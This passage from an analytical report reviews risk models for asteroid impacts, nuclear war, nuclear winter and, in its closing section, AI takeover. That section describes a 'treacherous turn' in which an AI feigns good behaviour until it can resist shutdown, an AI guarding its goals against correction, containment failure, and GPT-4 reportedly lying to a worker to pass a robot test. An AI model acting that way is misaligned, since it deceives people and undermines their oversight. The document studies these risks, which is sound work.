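| 1 in 1,000 | 28 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Food |
| 1 in 100 | 278 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Food |

Tracking does better than food at 1 in 10,000, the value Barrett considers most likely. Food does better on average because his range extends much further above that value than below it, and 90% of the probability lies above it. In *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues considered anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable for all nuclear wars. Food does better over most of that range, but not at the lowest values.

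The value of research depends on the same guess. If everyone knew that the yearly chance was 1 in 100, stockpiling food would be the better choice even if food were at its least effective and tracking at its most effective. Research on asteroids or grain would then be worth nothing for this decision, because it could not change the choice. Iskandar warns that relying on a single probability distribution makes such results look more precise than the evidence warrants, and recommends reporting how they vary across all plausible distributions.

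### Costs, independence and the threshold

The price of tracking matters just as much. Barrett took the $250 million a year from the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), which proposed spending that much for "somewhat under a decade", not for 30 years. Ten years would cost $2.5 billion and raise the figure for tracking to about 12 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar, slightly above the figure for food even with nuclear war included. But the Council's program would only test a deflection method on one asteroid, so a system ready to move a real threat would cost more.

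The result also depends on Barrett's assumption that tracking does not reduce the risk from dark comets. If better telescopes let the program halve that risk too, it could cost up to $40 billion and still match food stockpiles. As of October, NASA was still developing NEO Surveyor, a space telescope meant to find near-Earth objects (NASA 2026).

The food estimate could be wrong in either direction. Baum and colleagues say that surviving a large war between the United States and Russia would require ten years of food. At Barrett's price, stockpiling that much would be less cost-effective than tracking, even if it removed all the risk. But Barrett points out that people can eat stored food before it expires, so a stockpile's true cost is well below its purchase price.

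Barrett's assumption that an asteroid impact doesn't cause a nuclear war is harder to defend, though he notes that a larger fault tree could include such links. Baum (2018) argues in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* that a military could mistake an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack, so objects as small as one meter across deserve attention. If tracking prevented even one nuclear war in 750 by identifying such explosions, it would match food stockpiles. But a program built to find large asteroids would miss most of the small ones, so it might not prevent that many.

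The model also sets a threshold for global catastrophe and treats every event above it as equally bad. Barrett counts every nuclear war in his estimate as a global catastrophe. If only a third of them were severe enough, while every large impact still was, the yearly chance would drop to 1.2 in 10,000 and tracking would be the better choice. Baum thinks there may be no such threshold. Barrett agrees that a good decision should not depend heavily on where the threshold lies, but the decision in his example does.

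The list of remedies is also incomplete. Barrett widens the analysis to include nuclear war but adds no measure to prevent it, which favors food stockpiles because they are the only option included that helps. A $1 billion program that made nuclear war 0.1% less likely would be more than three times as cost-effective as stockpiling grain. Barrett also leaves out foods grown without sunlight, which he says might be more cost-effective than stockpiles, though he considers their performance more uncertain. Baum and colleagues had already ranked stockpiles behind both adapted farming and these alternative foods.

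## Estimating the probability and harm of nuclear war

In the food example, Barrett used an average chance of nuclear war of 0.037% a year. Four years earlier, he had helped to build a model with an average about fifty times as high, even though it covered only one way a war between the United States and Russia could start. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied wars that begin when a state wrongly believes it is under attack and fires in response. They left out deliberate first strikes and launches not ordered by national leaders.

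### From a false alarm to the president

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for attacks with satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and with radars, which follow missiles in flight. In the model, an alarm can pass through three conferences:

1. One type of sensor reports a possible attack, and NORAD calls a Missile Display Conference to check it. Nearly all alarms end here.
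2. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference and decides whether it has high or low confidence in the warning.
3. If its confidence is high, it calls a Missile Attack Conference. Officials brief the president and the secretary of defense, who must decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response.

The time left for that decision ranges from about half an hour, for a missile fired from another continent, to almost none, for one fired from a submarine near the coast.

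Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm times the two countries require evidence from both satellites and radar, but that in a crisis either is enough. Operators in a crisis may also treat an alarm they can't explain in time as a sign of attack. Russia's procedures are less well known, and they assume these are similar.

Real alarms have not always followed the chart. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe how a technician loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a live NORAD computer in November 1979. NORAD held a Threat Assessment Conference even though its satellites and radars showed nothing, and ended it after six minutes. A Russian alarm went further in January 1995, when radar picked up a scientific rocket off the coast of Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case used to authorize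 a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the rocket in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. Barrett and colleagues count the 1995 alarm as the only one in the United States or Russia to reach the level of a Missile Attack Conference.

Their fault tree shows how an inadvertent launch could happen. In calm times, a false alarm must be serious enough to prompt a Threat Assessment Conference, the alarm must then be promoted to a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader must order a launch. A second branch covers crises, when more kinds of alarm count as serious. Either branch can lead to a launch, and on both the alarm can come from an ordinary fault or from a terrorist's nuclear bomb that one country blames on the other.

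### Seven years of alarm records

The model's alarm counts cover only 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s. In those seven years, NORAD held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, about 143 on average. It held two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three years and none in the other four.

Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If a kind of event has a rate of x per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − exp(−xt). In the fault tree, OR adds rates, and AND multiplies a rate by the probability of the next failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose the two countries hold a total of four Threat Assessment Conferences a year on false alarms, one in 50 reaches a leader, and leaders launch in one in ten of those cases. The rate of inadvertent war is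 then 4 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.008 a year.

In a crisis, the model also includes first-stage alarms that operators don't explain in time. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained when the decision time w runs out is exp(−w/y), where y is the average time operators need to explain one. The most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. If Russia seems to be under attack from land-based missiles and has 16 minutes to decide, the chance is about 1%. If the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine and there is no time to decide, it is 100%.

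Barrett and colleagues base their estimate of how often crises occur on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a few lesser scares. Their ranges average out to one crisis about every 37 years, lasting around three weeks, so the two countries spend an average of only 14 hours a year in crisis.

The chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm is the hardest number to estimate, because no leader has ever done so. Barrett and colleagues use a Bayesian rule that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the record. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives it an average probability of 1/(n + 2). This gives one in three for calm times, for which they have one trial (Yeltsin's), and one in two for crises, for which they have none.

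A computer then ran the model 10,000 times using values from all these ranges, as in the food example. Analysts call this the Monte Carlo method.

### Danger Calm and Safe Calm

Analysts disagree about whether a president would believe an alarm outside a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues ran two versions of their model. In "Danger Calm", their main case, leaders might launch in response to an alarm at any time, while in "Safe Calm" they would do so only during a crisis.

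| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the range is 350 times the lower end in the first case and 5,000 times in the second. Barrett and colleagues say that readers should give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular values.

Crises account for about half the estimated risk in Danger Calm, although they fill only 14 hours a year. By this estimate, a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. Ordinary days contribute the other half because there are so many of them, yet most earlier writing on the subject had concentrated on crises. Nuclear terrorism hardly matters in the model as a source of false alarms. Barrett and colleagues warn that this could be wrong, because they assume that terrorists strike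 at random and don't wait for a crisis.

The means depend heavily on guesses about how likely leaders are to launch. If a leader would launch in only 1% of cases, in calm and crisis alike, the Danger Calm mean would drop from 2% to about 0.05%. The one scare in 1995 is too little evidence to rule out so low a rate. Barrett and colleagues concede that their method is better at producing a range than a best estimate, and that this weakness is clearest in the launch decision.

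The model also estimates the probability of promotion to the final conference as if no alarm had ever been promoted, although it counts the 1995 alarm as having reached that stage. Entering that alarm as one promotion would roughly double the estimate. The same rule raises the estimated probability of promotion when false alarms become rarer, because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers stop them in time. This cancels part of the benefit of having fewer alarms. The increase is a product of the statistics, since better sensors don't make officers more likely to believe a false alarm.

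As a check, Barrett and colleagues note that the early-warning systems had run for 37 years without an inadvertent war. That record would be surprising if the yearly probability were above 8%. At 2%, the chance of 37 years without such a war is 47%, so the record isn't enough to tell 2% from a far smaller probability.

### Moving submarines and lowering alert

The ranges are less of a problem for comparing policies, because many of the same uncertainties affect the risk both before and after a change. Barrett and colleagues tested two measures. In one, the countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that a submarine attack would take as long to arrive as one from land. In the other, which the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig had suggested, they secretly take their forces off alert part of the time. The model sets that at half the time. These are the median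 results:

| Change | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines does more, because it gives operators time to explain an alarm. In the earlier example, it would cut the chance of an unexplained alarm from 100% to 1%. Lowering the alert reduces the risk of a mistaken launch almost by definition, because a country that can't launch half the time can't launch by mistake during that time.

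Both measures have drawbacks. Submarines are built to hide, so each country would need a way to verify that the other's had moved. A country that relied on the arrangement would also be more exposed to a surprise attack. Podvig's scheme works only if the enemy can't tell when the forces are off alert. If one side learned to detect this first, it might be tempted to strike. The model does not estimate how either measure would change the risk of a deliberate attack, so it can't show that the total risk would fall. It is still a good reason to give decision time more attention than it gets.

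### Other estimates of the same danger

In *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, Baum (2018) found only about a dozen attempts in nearly four decades to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues used alarm records from a 1985 master's thesis by Barbara Marsh at the Naval Postgraduate School, but Marsh had drawn a far more reassuring conclusion from them. She required separate false alarms from satellites and radar to occur within 27 minutes of each other, the time a Soviet land-based missile would need to arrive. If each system gives one false alarm a year, the annual chance of this is about 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, which is 0.005%, or once in 20,000 years.

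Her figure is about one four-hundredth of the Danger Calm mean and depends on the assumption that the two systems never fail for the same reason. The 1979 tape incident gives some support to each view. A single mistake made NORAD's computers show a full-scale attack, but the independent sensors exposed the error within minutes.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, took another route in 2008. He modeled how a crisis like the one over Cuba could end in full-scale war between the United States and Russia:

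λ = λ(initiating event) × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Here λ is the yearly rate of such wars. P₁ is the chance that an initiating event becomes a major crisis, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this use becomes an all-out war. Hellman counted three initiating events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of them became a major crisis, so P₁ is a third. There is no historical data for P₂ or P₃, so he let each range from 10% to 50%. This puts λ between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

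Baum and colleagues object that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two numbers as well, because three events are a tiny sample and with slightly different luck there might have been one or five. They still like the method because each step in the chain is a point where someone could intervene, even if nobody knows the numbers.

Hellman also judged that deterrence fails at a rate of around 1% a year from all causes. Barrett and colleagues point out that this roughly matches their Danger Calm median, but the match only weakly supports their estimate. Their model covers only one cause, so a total of 1% would mean the other causes add almost nothing. The estimates also aren't independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

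In a 2013 study, Carl Lundgren estimated a 61% chance of nuclear war over the Cold War, or roughly 2% a year. For the Cuban missile crisis he used 21.3%, based on the personal guesses of President Kennedy and his national security adviser. Baum objects that many of the other inputs are Lundgren's own opinions and hard to assess. The published estimates range from a few thousandths of one percent to several percent a year, though they cover different kinds of war.

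### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

None of these models covered everything, and the 2018 model by Baum and colleagues was meant to. It divides nuclear wars by what the attacker believes. On one branch, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons but feels threatened and strikes first anyway. On the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already begun. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

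λ = λ(threat) × P(threat) + λ(false belief) × P(false belief)

Each λ on the right is the yearly rate of the triggering events, and each P is the chance that such an event leads to a nuclear strike. The two branches divide further into 14 scenarios. To go with them, Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents, which they thought was perhaps the largest such dataset available:

| Scenario | Incidents | Example |
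|---|---|---|
| Direct war, deliberate escalation | 11 | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Proxy war, deliberate escalation | 9 | Korean War, 1950–51 |
| Crisis, deliberate escalation | 9 | Berlin, 1961 |
| Direct war, unintended escalation | 2 | Six-Day War, 1967 |
| Proxy war, unintended escalation | 0 | – |
| Crisis, unintended escalation | 3 | Submarine B-59, 1962 |
| Unauthorized use of a state's weapon | 4 | Soviet coup attempt, 1991 |
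| Bomb built by a nonstate group | 4 | Al Qaeda's search for uranium, 1993–94 |
| Accidental explosion at home | 3 | Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 |
| Accidental explosion abroad | 0 | – |
| False alarm from a military exercise | 3 | NATO's Able Archer exercise, 1983 |
| False alarm from a nonmilitary event | 7 | Norwegian rocket, 1995 |
| False alarm from human error | 3 | NORAD training tape, 1979 |
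| False alarm from a technical fault | 2 | Faulty computer chip, 1980 |

In one entry, a bear set off an intruder alarm at an air defense site in Duluth, Minnesota, during the Cuban missile crisis. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm for a nuclear launch sounded instead, and bombers were heading for the runway before anyone realized the mistake.

The counts don't measure how often these events happen, because Baum and colleagues searched more thoroughly for wars than for terrorist plots and know more about American mishaps than about other countries'. The entries also differ enormously in importance. The list includes both the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist.

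Some entries contain mistakes. The dataset lists the crash of an American bomber at Thule, in Greenland, under accidents at home, although Greenland belongs to Denmark. Moving it to accidents abroad would fill one of the two empty rows. The mistake matters because Baum and colleagues rightly separate the two kinds of accident. A government is more likely to mistake a bomb exploding on its soil for an attack if the bomb is foreign.

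### The submarine B-59

The best-known incident on the list shows why it is hard to turn history into probabilities. On or around October 27, 1962, the US Navy dropped small practice depth charges near Cuba to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. It had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and its crew did not know whether war had begun.

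In one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and only the refusal of another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented its launch. The submarine's communications officer later agreed that Arkhipov helped to calm the captain and that there was some danger of an accident, but he said the crew never came close to launching on purpose. Sources also disagree about whether the crew could fire without an order from Moscow.

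Baum and colleagues describe such decisions with two quantities, a person's inclination to use nuclear weapons and the threshold it must cross. In the first account, Savitsky's inclination crossed his threshold but Arkhipov's did not, and in the second, neither man's did. The incident is also hard to classify in the model. If the torpedo had gone off, the United States might have seen it as an act of war, which puts the incident under unintended escalation in a crisis. If the officers had acted against orders, it could equally belong under unauthorized use.

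Suppose a historian who believes the first account puts the chance of a launch that day at one in three, and one who believes the second puts it at one in a thousand. Averaged over the 72 years the dataset covers, the B-59 incident alone would then add either 0.5% or 0.001% a year to the estimated rate of nuclear use. New research on Soviet submarines might show which estimate is closer, but the other incidents are disputed in the same way. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a London think tank, concluded in 2014 that the world had come close to nuclear use many times. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that it had never come close since the Second World War.

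### Why Baum and colleagues gave no number

For this reason they declined to estimate the probability. An estimate at that stage would have needed "considerable guesswork", they wrote, and would probably have been badly wrong. They also rejected the simplest calculation, one nuclear war in 72 years, or 1.4% a year. That war took place in 1945, when only one country had nuclear weapons and did not have to fear retaliation. Tensions have since risen and fallen, so no single rate fits every year. A count of past wars also ignores the near misses, some of which might have led to nuclear war.

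The count is also subject to what statisticians call an observer selection effect. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice, so people who look back will always find a past without such a war, however dangerous it was. This is another reason the quiet decades in Barrett's check are weak evidence that the risk is low.

Yet Baum and colleagues also insist that the probability can be quantified, and that trying is not "doomed to hopeless guesswork". Both positions are defensible, but they have not yet demonstrated the second. They suggest rating how close each incident came to nuclear war and adding expert judgment where historical evidence is lacking. The dispute over the B-59 would then become a dispute over its rating. Their refusal to give an estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, in which two of the three used a one-in-two guess for a leader's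 decision in a crisis. Readers of that paper could at least see how much depended on the guess.

Without numbers, the model can't settle the policy questions that motivated it, such as how quickly nuclear forces should be ready to fire. High alert may discourage a deliberate attack by making a disarming first strike harder, but it also makes a mistaken launch easier. Suppose that on high alert, deliberate attack and mistaken launch contribute 0.3% and 0.4% a year to the probability of nuclear war, for a total of 0.7%. If low alert changes these to 0.4% and 0.2%, the total falls to 0.6% and forces should move to low alert. If weaker deterrence instead raises the first number to 0.6%, while the second still falls to 0.2%, the total rises to 0.8% and forces should stay on high alert. The equation is still useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about.

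### What a nuclear war would do

Risk also depends on severity, which GCRI addressed in a companion model. *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) starts from five effects of a nuclear explosion: heat, blast, ionizing radiation, an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics, and human perceptions. Perceptions are an unusual item, and casualty counts do not include their effects. Baum suggests that Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have changed attitudes to war in ways that shaped the whole Cold War.

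The effects feed into 15 interconnected modules, such as fire, food insecurity, healthcare and "general malfunction of society". Heat starts fires, and their smoke blocks sunlight. Less sunlight means colder weather and less rain, so harvests fail. Hungry people fall ill and can't work, disease spreads, and law and order may break down. The modules can be reused, like pieces of a computer program, because different kinds of damage can have the same consequences. For instance, the blast, the electromagnetic pulse or the loss of solar power under a dark sky can each cause a power failure.

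If nuclear war caused agriculture to collapse, greenhouse gas emissions from farming would fall, but survivors might burn more coal and gas if solar and hydroelectric power faltered. It is therefore unclear whether nuclear war would slow global warming or speed it up in the long run, and Baum found hardly any earlier discussion of the question. He considers disease potentially one of the largest effects of nuclear war. The 1918 influenza killed many more people than the First World War, and it might have been much milder without the war.

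On its website, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls its nuclear war models the "most sophisticated" in existence. They cover more ground than the others. But the impacts model maps the effects of nuclear war without quantifying them, and at the end of 2018 there was still no link between the probability and impacts models. That link would describe the war itself, meaning who fights, how many weapons they use and on what targets. Without it, nobody can use the models to get from the probability of a war to a death toll.

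Baum defends starting with the full list of effects instead of the ones that are easy to calculate, and told GCRI's newsletter readers that secondary effects on infrastructure, the economy and psychology were often overlooked. The US Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point in 1979, warning that the incalculable effects of nuclear war matter at least as much as the calculable ones. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that large gaps in knowledge still prevent precise estimates of the harm to people and societies.

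### Is anyone asking for the analysis?

Baum's 2018 review set out the gaps in the research, but he thought the main obstacle was nuclear policymakers' lack of interest. Until that changed, he saw "little reason" to keep producing analyses of nuclear war risk, and he urged his colleagues to spend their time on outreach instead.

Baum illustrates the gap with a 1995 paper in which one adviser tells a president there is a 20% chance that an attack is under way, and another says 30%. The president trusts them equally and settles on 25%. Baum comments that Americans have not yet elected a president with the training to reason this way.

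His conclusion rests on what he calls his brief experience with nuclear policymakers, not on a study of them, and it is only partly convincing. Policymakers do seem to ignore even the existing literature, but a defense minister who reads that the yearly risk lies between 0.02% and 7% has some excuse for turning to other advice. The submarine result is easier to use, because moving submarines away from the coast lowers the estimated risk of a mistaken launch in both versions of the model. Policymakers might listen to work like this without first being persuaded of the value of risk analysis.

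### Fifty weapons for the whole world

Baum had already tried another way to reach governments, by offering them a policy that fitted what they wanted. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) began from research on nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities would cause. In the best-studied scenario, India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. About five million tonnes of smoke rise above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years. Average temperatures fall by about 1.25°C in the first year, and harvests in China and the American Midwest shrink by 10–30%. By one estimate, two billion people would be at risk of starvation. For comparison, the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 0.5°C and caused serious food shortages.

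At the time there were about 16,000 nuclear weapons in the world. The states that owned them would not give them up because they believed the weapons deterred attack. Baum therefore asked whether these states could deter attack with forces that would not risk nuclear winter. He proposed a limit of about 50 nuclear weapons, shared among all countries, with non-nuclear weapons providing the rest of the deterrence. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea would have had to make radical cuts.

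Baum based his proposed limit of 50 nuclear weapons on caution rather than a calculation. In *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, Baum (2015) wrote that nobody knows how severe the consequences would be for humanity. He argued that even a small chance of permanently ending civilization is worth avoiding, so the world should start with a limit low enough to be confident about. Governments could raise it later if research showed that more weapons were safe. Even a limit of 50 would not guarantee safety, since a small nuclear war could start a new arms race and then a larger war.

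Three years later, Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018) seriously challenged the science behind the limit in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated the fires of a regional war in more detail and found 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier figure, but most of it never rose above the weather, which soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. If they are right, a limit of 50 is stricter than it needs to be for wars of that size. Their result doesn't settle what thousands of weapons would do, and Baum's method allows for this kind of correction.

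### The critics and Baum's reply

The substitutes caused an uproar. Baum had listed non-contagious biological weapons among the more promising ones, although an international treaty bans them. Foreign Policy In Focus' *What if nuclear war no longer resulted in nuclear winter* called the thesis "unusual", a milder reaction than most. Baum's (2015) *Debate Page* records the argument, which began on Twitter and moved to a roundtable in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

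Most of the objections there concerned biological weapons. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, defended the ban, arguing that it makes the United States safer. Gregory Koblentz, another specialist, wrote that physics, unlike biology, favors deterrence. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warned of proliferation, and Brett Edwards of the University of Bath called the idea a false allure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence* (2015). The policy objection is strong because the ban protects every country, and a major power that made an exception for itself would give others an excuse to do the same.

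Contemporary Security Policy, the journal that had published the article, then held a symposium on it. Christian Enemark wrote of his "discontent" with winter-safe deterrence, Jean Pascal Zanders called his essay "Denying disarmament", and Patricia Lewis, whose work on near misses Baum had cited elsewhere, contributed the third critique. Zanders's title points to a deeper problem than the choice of substitute. Much of the disarmament movement wants states to stop relying on threats of mass destruction, while Baum's plan accepts the threats and looks for a less dangerous way to make them.

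Baum (2015) replied in *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* that the discussion had helped refine the idea and shown how people might receive it. On the main point, he conceded on his debate page that non-contagious biological weapons were "not so promising after all", and he agreed that the treaty should survive. He still defended publishing the proposal, and complained that harsh reactions push researchers towards safer and less original ideas. He also regretted not knowing that the treaty's fortieth anniversary was coming up. The journal shortlisted Baum's article for its prize for the best paper of the year.

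The concession doesn't affect the limit on arsenals, but it weakens the claim that states could keep to it and still feel secure. Fifty weapons divided among nine nuclear-armed states would be five or six each. A state that hid a few dozen more would have more than all the others' declared stocks combined, so rivals would need great confidence in one another's counts.

Weaker deterrents might also deter less and allow more conventional wars. Baum addressed this in a column the same year, comparing the risks of nuclear and non-nuclear war. He favored rapid disarmament because nuclear winter would be so severe. By 2018 he was "not convinced" that this analysis was correct, since it had left out how different wars might alter the long-term course of civilization.

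## Modeling an AI takeover, before and after large language models

GCRI had alarm records and sixty historical incidents to draw on when modeling nuclear war. Baum and Barrett wanted to model AI takeover catastrophe, in which an AI system gains control of the world and harms or kills humanity, but they had no incidents to work from because nobody had built a system capable of it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, therefore built a fault tree called ASI-PATH from other people's published arguments.

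The tree follows a story that Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). Humans create a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It makes a more intelligent successor, which does the same, and this recursive self-improvement, or "takeoff", ends in one or more superintelligences. A superintelligence then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and uses it in a way that causes a catastrophe.

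### Six conditions that must all hold

The tree has two main branches, and a catastrophe needs both. On the first, an ASI becomes able to take over:

- Takeoff is possible. Some skeptics doubt that humans could ever build a human-level AI, or that such an AI could go on to build a superintelligence.
- Humans build a seed AI. It might have a new design, or it might emulate a human brain, in which case someone must scan a whole brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run it.
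- Containment fails. People might stop the AI from improving itself, cut the finished superintelligence off from the world, or have other AI systems police it.

On the second, the ASI uses that ability harmfully:

- Humans fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not give itself safe goals. Some writers expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative. Others reply that even playing chess well is a dangerous goal, since a machine might hoard the world's resources to play better.
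- Nothing deters it. Bostrom argues that nothing could.

If, to use invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that takeoff is possible, a 50% chance that humans then build a seed AI, and a 50% chance that containment fails, the first branch comes to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. If there is a 50% chance that humans fail to make the goals safe, an 80% chance that the ASI fails to correct them, and a 100% chance that deterrence fails, the second branch comes to 40%. The chance of catastrophe is 20% of 40%, or 8%. Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total.

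Barrett and Baum assume that losing control of the world to an AI is not a catastrophe in itself, though they admit this is contestable. Anyone who rejects the assumption can ignore the second branch, which raises the risk in the example to 20%.

The multiplication also gives the wrong answer if one cause makes several conditions more likely, as bad wiring did in the house fire. Suppose a careless laboratory and a careful one are equally likely to build the seed AI. Containment and safe goals each fail 90% of the time in the careless laboratory and 10% of the time in the careful one. Each fails half the time on average, but both fail in 41% of cases instead of 25%, and the total rises from 8% to 13%.

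ASI-PATH goes several layers deeper, and the logic there is shakier. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but in their next sentence they require both to fail. If the first fails half the time and the second 80% of the time, the chance that containment fails is 90% with "or" and 40% with "and". The "and" reading fits their own definition of containment, which includes anything that keeps an ASI from gaining the decisive advantage.

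They are more careful about safe goals. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay the same through every round of self-improvement, or openness to training along the way. They label the connection between the four "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or an AI would need all of them. If each measure fails 30% of the time, independently, the chance of failure is under 1% if one is enough and 76% if all four are needed, so settling that question would matter far more than refining the 30% figure.

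### Bostrom and Goertzel disagree

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added them, using published arguments between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher. Goertzel had ties to GCRI. Baum's *Publications* lists him as a co-author of the paper on how soon experts expected human-level AI, and he commented on a draft of the 2017 paper.

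Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of the six conditions. On containment, Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI works out that people will reprogram it or shut it down if it misbehaves, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to turn against them. Goertzel thinks an AI below human intelligence would lie poorly and give itself away first. Baum and colleagues call this early exposure the "sordid stumble".

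Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is much easier to give. Goertzel leans toward the view that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but that AI keeps getting better at learning hard things.

Bostrom and Goertzel differ on whether an AI that starts with bad values could acquire better ones. Bostrom expects it to protect whatever goals it has, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, though he concedes that these might permit things people would find abhorrent.

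Baum and colleagues translated each position into a probability, then added weights for how plausible they found each man's argument:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| The ASI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

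Multiplying down the columns gives a 51% chance of catastrophe for Bostrom and 10% for Goertzel. The weighted average is about 25%, and equal weights give 26%.

The table also shows which disagreements most affect the total. Substituting Bostrom's number for containment alone raises Goertzel's total from 10% to only 12%. Substituting Bostrom's view on whether an AI would correct its own goals raises it to 19%, and his view on whether humans can set the goals raises it to 22.5%. On these numbers, the two would do better to argue about how machines learn values than about the treacherous turn.

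Baum and colleagues made up the numbers themselves rather than getting them from either man. They say they did so "with little effort", mainly for illustration, and warn that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also set the other three conditions to 100%, although they thought it far from certain that anyone would build a seed AI. If the chance of someone building one were 10%, their 25% would become 2.5%. Baum later criticized Lundgren's estimate of nuclear war for relying on Lundgren's own opinions, a criticism that also applies to these numbers.

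The exercise is more useful for thinking about confinement, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. Bostrom has proposed isolating even the scientists on an international ASI project. Goertzel prefers an open project, because an AI that deals with many people may learn their values better. Confinement therefore makes containment failure less likely but may make it more likely that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe. Suppose it cut the chance of containment failure from the weighted 51% to 30%. It would still be worth having unless it raised the chance of failing to make the goals safe from 55% to about 94%. Nobody knows whether it would, but the two sides would be arguing about the same quantity.

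### Seven things a takeover might require

After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, people began to worry that AI systems already in use might take over. These systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) compared what LLMs could do with what a takeover might require. The journal *Risk Analysis* printed it in April 2025.

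Baum dropped AGI and superintelligence from the analysis because the question is whether a system can take over, not how intelligent it is. He also allowed for two kinds of takeover. In the rapid kind, as in ASI-PATH, a single system might turn the world's resources into a giant factory for predicting text. In the other, people gradually hand the economy to many connected systems until they can no longer switch the systems off, and the systems eventually displace them.

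His equation keeps the two branches of the earlier tree:

R = P_T(C1 … C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk, P_T is the probability that a system is able to take over, and P_K is the probability that it then does so with catastrophic results. The first six characteristics, C1 to C6, come from Bostrom's book. These are the seven, with the evidence Baum found:

- Intelligence amplification (C1): the system can improve its own abilities. In one experiment, researchers had language models write a million programming problems with solutions, then trained the models on them to improve their coding. But such gains were confined to narrow subjects, and leading models improved because companies spent heavily on computing power and engineering.
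- Strategizing (C2): it can plan towards distant goals against intelligent opponents. Researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. It offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".
- Social manipulation (C3): it can get people to help it, knowingly or not. GPT-4 had reportedly told a worker that it was a person with poor eyesight, so that he would solve a test meant to keep out robots. More advanced models also did better at a game in which one player secretly kills the others. But LLMs often made things up or missed the point.
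- Hacking (C4): it can break into computers to pursue its goals. People were using LLMs to find security flaws and write attacks, but the models served as tools and did not run operations on their own.
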